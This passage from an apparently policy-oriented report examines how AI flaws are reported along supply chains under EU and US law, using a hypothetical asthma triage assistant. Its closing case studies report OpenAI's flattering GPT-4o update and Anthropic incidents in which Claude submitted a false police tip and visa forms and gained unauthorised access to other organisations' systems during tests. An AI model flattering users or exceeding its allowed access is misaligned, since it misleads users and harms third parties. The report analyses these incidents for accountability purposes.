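Suppose the developer's staff find the asthma flaw today, in December 2026, and the assistant is on sale in the EU. The developer should arguably add the flaw to its documentation, but it does not have to report it to a regulator. If the fine-tuner finds the flaw instead, the AI Act does not yet require it to tell anyone, and the clinic group can keep using the assistant without breaking the Act. Medical device law could require the fine-tuner to report a near miss, or a recall it starts for safety reasons, but only if the assistant is a medical device.

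The answer will change by autumn 2028 if the assistant is high-risk and not exempt as an older product. A fine-tuner that finds the flaw will then have to correct or withdraw the assistant and tell the clinics and the regulator. If a nurse at the clinic group notices the pattern first, the group will have to stop using the assistant and report the pattern. The developer's duty will hardly change unless its written agreement with the fine-tuner requires a warning.

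In the United States, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would require any of these companies to file a report at this stage. The duty to warn after a sale might apply, but a court would decide whether it did only after someone had sued.

### The triage assistant after an injury

Suppose the patient collapses on 1 September 2028 and the clinic group learns of it the next day. The group must tell the fine-tuner immediately. If the assistant is high-risk but not a medical device, the fine-tuner must report to the national authority by 17 September, or by 12 September if the patient dies. If it is a medical device, the fine-tuner reports the injury under device law instead.

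The developer probably also has to report the injury to the AI Office if its model poses systemic risk and it knows that the injury happened. The clinic group has no duty to tell the developer, and the fine-tuner has none unless its agreement with the developer creates one, so the developer might first hear of the injury from a journalist.

None of these AI laws specifically requires a company to find and warn the patients who received wrong advice from the assistant in August. The regulator might order a recall, but most of those patients would have no reason to connect it with the advice they received weeks earlier.

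### Flaws that no duty reaches

Most AI products fall outside the high-risk rules. The European Commission says that, when it proposed the Act, an estimated 85% of AI systems would face no requirements under it. If a general chatbot gives the same bad advice about an inhaler, its maker may have no duty to report the flaw before someone is hurt, because nobody sold it as a triage tool.

A cloud company that resells only the model may also have no duty to pass on a warning, because the Act's duties for distributors concern AI systems. If the developer tells the cloud company about a flaw but nobody tells the fine-tuner, the fine-tuner may have to rely on its contract.

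Flaws that appear only when companies combine their products can also go unreported, because a duty to report known flaws does not cover those that none of the companies knows about.

### Can a report be used in a lawsuit?

The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Cyber Resilience Act similarly provides that notifying the authorities does not in itself increase a company's liability. But neither statement makes the facts in a report secret. Although the AI Office may use what it collects in an investigation only for the purposes of the AI Act, a court hearing the patient's claim could order the company to hand over its own copy.

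Similarly, under SB 53, a journalist cannot obtain a developer's incident report through a public records request, but the law does not stop an injured person's lawyers from demanding it in discovery.

A company's breach of a safety rule can help a claimant more directly. Under the EU's product liability rules, courts presume that a product is defective if it violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The preamble mentions products that lack legally required logging functions. A missed reporting deadline is harder for a claimant to use. If the fine-tuner reports the September collapse a month late, the delay did not make the assistant less safe and cannot have caused that collapse. The late report could help a patient harmed afterwards, who might show that the regulator would have stopped the assistant before then if the report had arrived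 on time.

In the United States, many courts treat violating a safety law as negligence if the law was meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm the claimant suffered. This rule would do little to help the asthma patient, because SB 53 addresses catastrophes.

A confidential report also costs a company less than a public recall, because it does not alert past victims who could bring claims. Companies should therefore be more willing to make one, although the regulator may then order a recall that prompts those claims.

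The fines may be too small to overcome that fear. In the earlier example with $90 million of past harm, the expected penalty for silence had to reach $18 million to remove the motive to hide the defect. A small fine-tuner with a turnover of €5 million faces a fine of at most €150,000 under the AI Act. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is a minor expense for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

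### Do these duties reward companies for not looking?

Almost every deadline starts when a company learns something, so companies may gain by testing less, as economic theory predicts for mandatory disclosure.

The wording of the duties limits this advantage. A deployer must act when it has "reason to consider" that a system is dangerous, so a clinic group that ignores a folder of complaints could break the Act even if it never concludes that the assistant is at fault. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty is easier to avoid, because it applies only once the manufacturer becomes aware of an attack.

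Separate duties to look for flaws should work better. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their products perform after sale. The Omnibus replaced the planned compulsory template for this monitoring with guidance, due by September 2027. This will give a fine-tuner more freedom to design monitoring that suits its product, but also to leave out awkward questions, such as how many patients went to hospital after the assistant told them to wait.

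Developers of the most advanced models must already test for systemic risks. The Code of Practice names four that every signatory must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Poor medical advice is not one of them, so a developer could test its model thoroughly under the Code without learning how it responds to a man whose inhaler has stopped working.

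## What happens now when someone finds a flaw in an AI system?

Someone who finds a flaw in an AI system has to work out which company to tell, and that company rarely passes the report on. Most developers' reporting channels are meant for security flaws, so a nurse who notices that an AI system misses asthma emergencies has few obvious places to report the problem.

### The existing channels

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 prominent systems for reporting AI flaws, as they stood between July 2025 and January 2026. Four belong to developers (two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google). The other eight accept reports about any company's AI. They include the software security coordinator CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database, which mainly collects cases that have appeared in the news.

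Only three of the 12 channels let people report anonymously. Nine have a route to public disclosure, and eight have a process for coordinating with other organisations. The table shows the developers' four channels and two of the others.

| Channel | Scope | Anonymous reports? | Process for sharing reports? | Route to publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Security flaws | Yes | Yes | Yes |
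| Google's AI bounty | Security flaws | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Security flaws | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's content form | Safety incidents | No | No | No |
| CERT/CC | Security flaws | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | All flaws and incidents | Yes | No | Yes |

The asthma flaw involves no attacker, so it falls outside the security channels. Of the developers' four channels, OpenAI's content form fits best, but it is also the only one with no process for sharing reports and no way for them to be published.

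Many AI researchers who look for flaws did not know that these channels existed. The forms range from seven fields to 53, but most have a standard field for the model's name and none for its version or the product through which the person used it. The triage developer would need both, because the fine-tuner may have built the assistant on a version that the developer no longer sells.

### Reports that go no further

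Processes for sharing reports exist, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. A researcher who finds a flaw common to ten developers' models may therefore have to fill in ten forms, and any developer the researcher doesn't contact may never hear of the flaw.

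The paper attributes this silence to competition between developers but does not measure the effect. Between June and August 2025, its team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people from AI developers. The team asked them how to design a better form, not why companies don't disclose flaws. The participants came mostly from developers, universities and safety or security organisations, so the consultation reveals little about clinics and other deployers. The interviews by Schwarcz and colleagues are more useful for direct testimony about motives, but they concern cyberattacks.

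The paper also discusses "strict-liability cases", but it uses the term for crimes such as possessing child sexual abuse material, not for product liability.

### One form for many recipients

FLARE-AI, the reporting system the team built, starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the last question stops the normal process and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are required, though a detailed report can fill up to 30.

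The consultation shaped many of these choices. Companies that receive reports wanted more detail, while security researchers warned that long forms put people off. Reporters can mark the AI system as "unknown", which would help a nurse who knows only the assistant's brand name. The team also changed the "policy violations" field to "potential policy violations", because the original label seemed to make reporters admit their own wrongdoing.

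FLARE-AI turns the answers into a machine-readable file and suggests recipients based on the model and the type of flaw. The reporter can send the file to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases, or download it without sending it. The system does not store reports by default, partly because a central collection of uncorrected flaws would attract attackers.

FLARE-AI does not yet handle flaws that spread along the supply chain, through fine-tuning or through access to another company's model. Longpre and colleagues leave these to future work. If the nurse marks the model as unknown, the system cannot identify which developer to notify. It also cannot make a recipient reply, correct the flaw or warn customers, and it does not produce reports in the formats that regulators require. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, which helped the team remove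 confusing questions. There are no results yet on whether the system leads to more reports or faster corrections.

A recipient may also doubt that the flaw exists. At a 2024 event at the hacker conference DEF CON, participants had to support their reports with valid statistics, and an independent panel resolved disagreements. A similar panel could settle such disputes, for example by deciding whether one missed emergency in a hundred counts as a flaw.

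### From the clinic to the developer

Suppose a nurse notices in March that the assistant has told three asthma patients to wait. The nurse enters this in the clinic group's incident log and risks little beyond annoying a manager. The manager decides whether to contact the fine-tuner, probably through its support desk. A report would create a dated record that the group knew of the danger. The conversations also contain medical information, so someone has to remove the patients' details before sharing them. A busy manager might instead send a description too vague for the fine-tuner to reproduce the flaw.

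The fine-tuner's support staff have to recognise the message as a safety report and not an ordinary complaint. Its managers then decide whether to tell the developer, either through one of the developer's forms or through the cloud company that resells the model. If they do, they risk showing that the fine-tuner's own appointment records caused the error.

A firm that reports a flaw might also put its access to the model at risk. OpenAI's older Business Terms allowed it to suspend a customer to prevent a "credible risk of harm or liability to us". A report that an OpenAI model is sending asthma patients home could describe such a risk. OpenAI may never have used the clause this way, but a firm with only one product would have reason to worry.

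If the report goes through the reseller, its support staff must decide whether to forward it. The reseller risks little by forwarding it but also gains little, and may think the developer and the fine-tuner should settle the problem.

In the end, the developer decides whether the flaw is real and who else should know. Warning the other 299 triage services would mean admitting the flaw to customers who have not noticed it.

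Suppose the fine-tuner buys directly from the developer, so that a report passes from the nurse to the manager, then to the fine-tuner, and then to the developer. If people pass on 70% of reports at each step, the developer receives only 34%. If nurses at five clinics notice the flaw independently, the developer has an 88% chance of receiving at least one report, but on average it receives fewer than two, which would probably look like isolated complaints rather than a pattern.

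### From the developer to the patient

If the developer's own testers find the flaw, its safety, product and legal staff decide whether to tell customers. They could send an email, or add a line to the release notes or the model's documentation. Telling customers could lose the company sales and create evidence of what it knew. If the flaw affects medical triage, the staff may not know which customers offer it, so they would have to alarm thousands of businesses or hope that the right ones read the notes.

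A company that fine-tunes a model bought through a reseller may not be on the developer's mailing list. In that case, the reseller decides whether to forward the developer's warning about a flaw, either by email or through its customer website. The reseller bears almost none of the liability for injuries, but forwarding the warning could reduce its income from the model.

The fine-tuner can quickly test whether its assistant has the same flaw. It then decides whether to email the clinics. Doing so could lead to demands for refunds and claims under its indemnity, and it may need its insurer's approval and the developer's permission first.

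The clinic group has to decide whether to contact patients. It can switch the assistant off in minutes, but to find the people who received bad advice last month, it has to search the logs and make phone calls. These calls are the most important warning for patients, and one might get someone to hospital in time. But a call might also prompt a claim, and the clinic group bears most of that loss, so it has more to lose by warning patients than any other company in the supply chain.

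### What outside researchers face

An outside researcher could test the triage assistant by sending it invented symptoms. This would break few rules unless the terms of service restrict benchmarking. Testing a model's safeguards is riskier. Anthropic's usage policy has prohibited jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its safeguards) unless the company authorises them first, and OpenAI's terms for individual users have also prohibited bypassing its safety measures.

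OpenAI's older business terms banned "model extraction or stealing attacks" and attempts to discover the services' underlying components. A customer that broke these rules could owe OpenAI for indirect losses, which the contract otherwise excluded. OpenAI could also close the customer's account for serious or repeated policy violations, and losing the account could be enough to end a research project.

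American copyright law offers researchers little help. In 2024 researchers asked for AI safety work to be exempted from the federal ban on breaking digital locks. The Copyright Office advised against the exemption, largely because it thought the obstacles to this work came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from the ban.

Bug bounties pay for only a narrow range of this work. According to Longpre and colleagues, Google's bounty programme covers three of the four kinds of prompt attack the company recognises, and reports about harmful content have to go elsewhere. Anthropic's bounty for flaws in model safety is by invitation only. A researcher who found the asthma error would probably not be paid.

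OpenAI and Anthropic have published safe harbour policies that treat good-faith security research as authorised if the researcher follows their rules. In 2025, these policies covered security vulnerabilities, and the companies directed complaints about what a model says to other channels. OpenAI also required researchers to keep a vulnerability confidential until its security team approved publication, which it aimed to do within 90 days.

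A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. Someone who wanted to test whether patients' records could be extracted from the triage assistant might need permission from the developer, the reseller, the fine-tuner and the clinic group. In 2024 Longpre and other researchers called on developers to protect safety research from account suspensions as well as lawsuits.

### OpenAI's flattering update

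On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users excessively. OpenAI later said the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. It published a short explanation the next day and a longer one on 2 May.

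In its longer account, OpenAI said that some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company had no specific test for flattery, and its other tests and a trial with users had gone well, so it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and admitted that it had not announced the change properly, because it had expected the change to be subtle. It promised to describe known limitations when it announced future updates.

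OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself, so it could withdraw the update without any other company's help. Its public explanations dealt with ChatGPT and do not appear to mention a separate notice to businesses that build on its models. Those businesses could read the explanations, but they had to work out for themselves whether the version they used had the same problem.

Nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that liability influenced its decision. In November 2025, plaintiffs in seven California lawsuits alleged that the company had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously flattering. Their claims concern GPT-4o in general rather than the April update specifically, and there is no evidence that OpenAI's openness about that update prompted them.

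### Anthropic's incidents on real websites

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a website where Philadelphia's police collect tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form as if it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and was not forwarded to the police.

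Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The next day it told the State Department that a model had submitted 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes a White House task force as saying that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. The company therefore took about ten weeks to discover the false tip and another week or two to report it. A legal deadline that starts on discovery could have shortened only the second delay.

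*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable and complained that they had heard nothing for months.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests that were supposed to be offline. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Staff found the fourth in August, in transcripts the search had missed, while gathering material for a review by METR, an outside evaluator.

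Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and reported on 9 September that it had found no other cases as severe. It considers the incidents on government websites much less serious, which may be why they came to light later.

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The paper describes cases in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and reached data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It gave transparency as its reason for publishing, and no source shows that liability affected what it disclosed or when.

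Anthropic says it briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. No public account appears to describe a separate notice to resellers or the businesses that build on Claude. Anthropic was running the model itself, so none of those businesses was involved in the incidents. But a company that uses Haiku 4.5 to fill in web forms for its customers would want to know that the model had submitted false ones.

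The White House task force responded that notifying the affected parties was "not optional" for any AI company. As Curi and colleagues point out, its statement did not give the penalty a company would face for staying silent. The task force demanded that Anthropic be open with "the entities involved and the public", but did not mention companies that build on a developer's model. A triage firm would therefore learn of such an incident from the public report, like everyone else.
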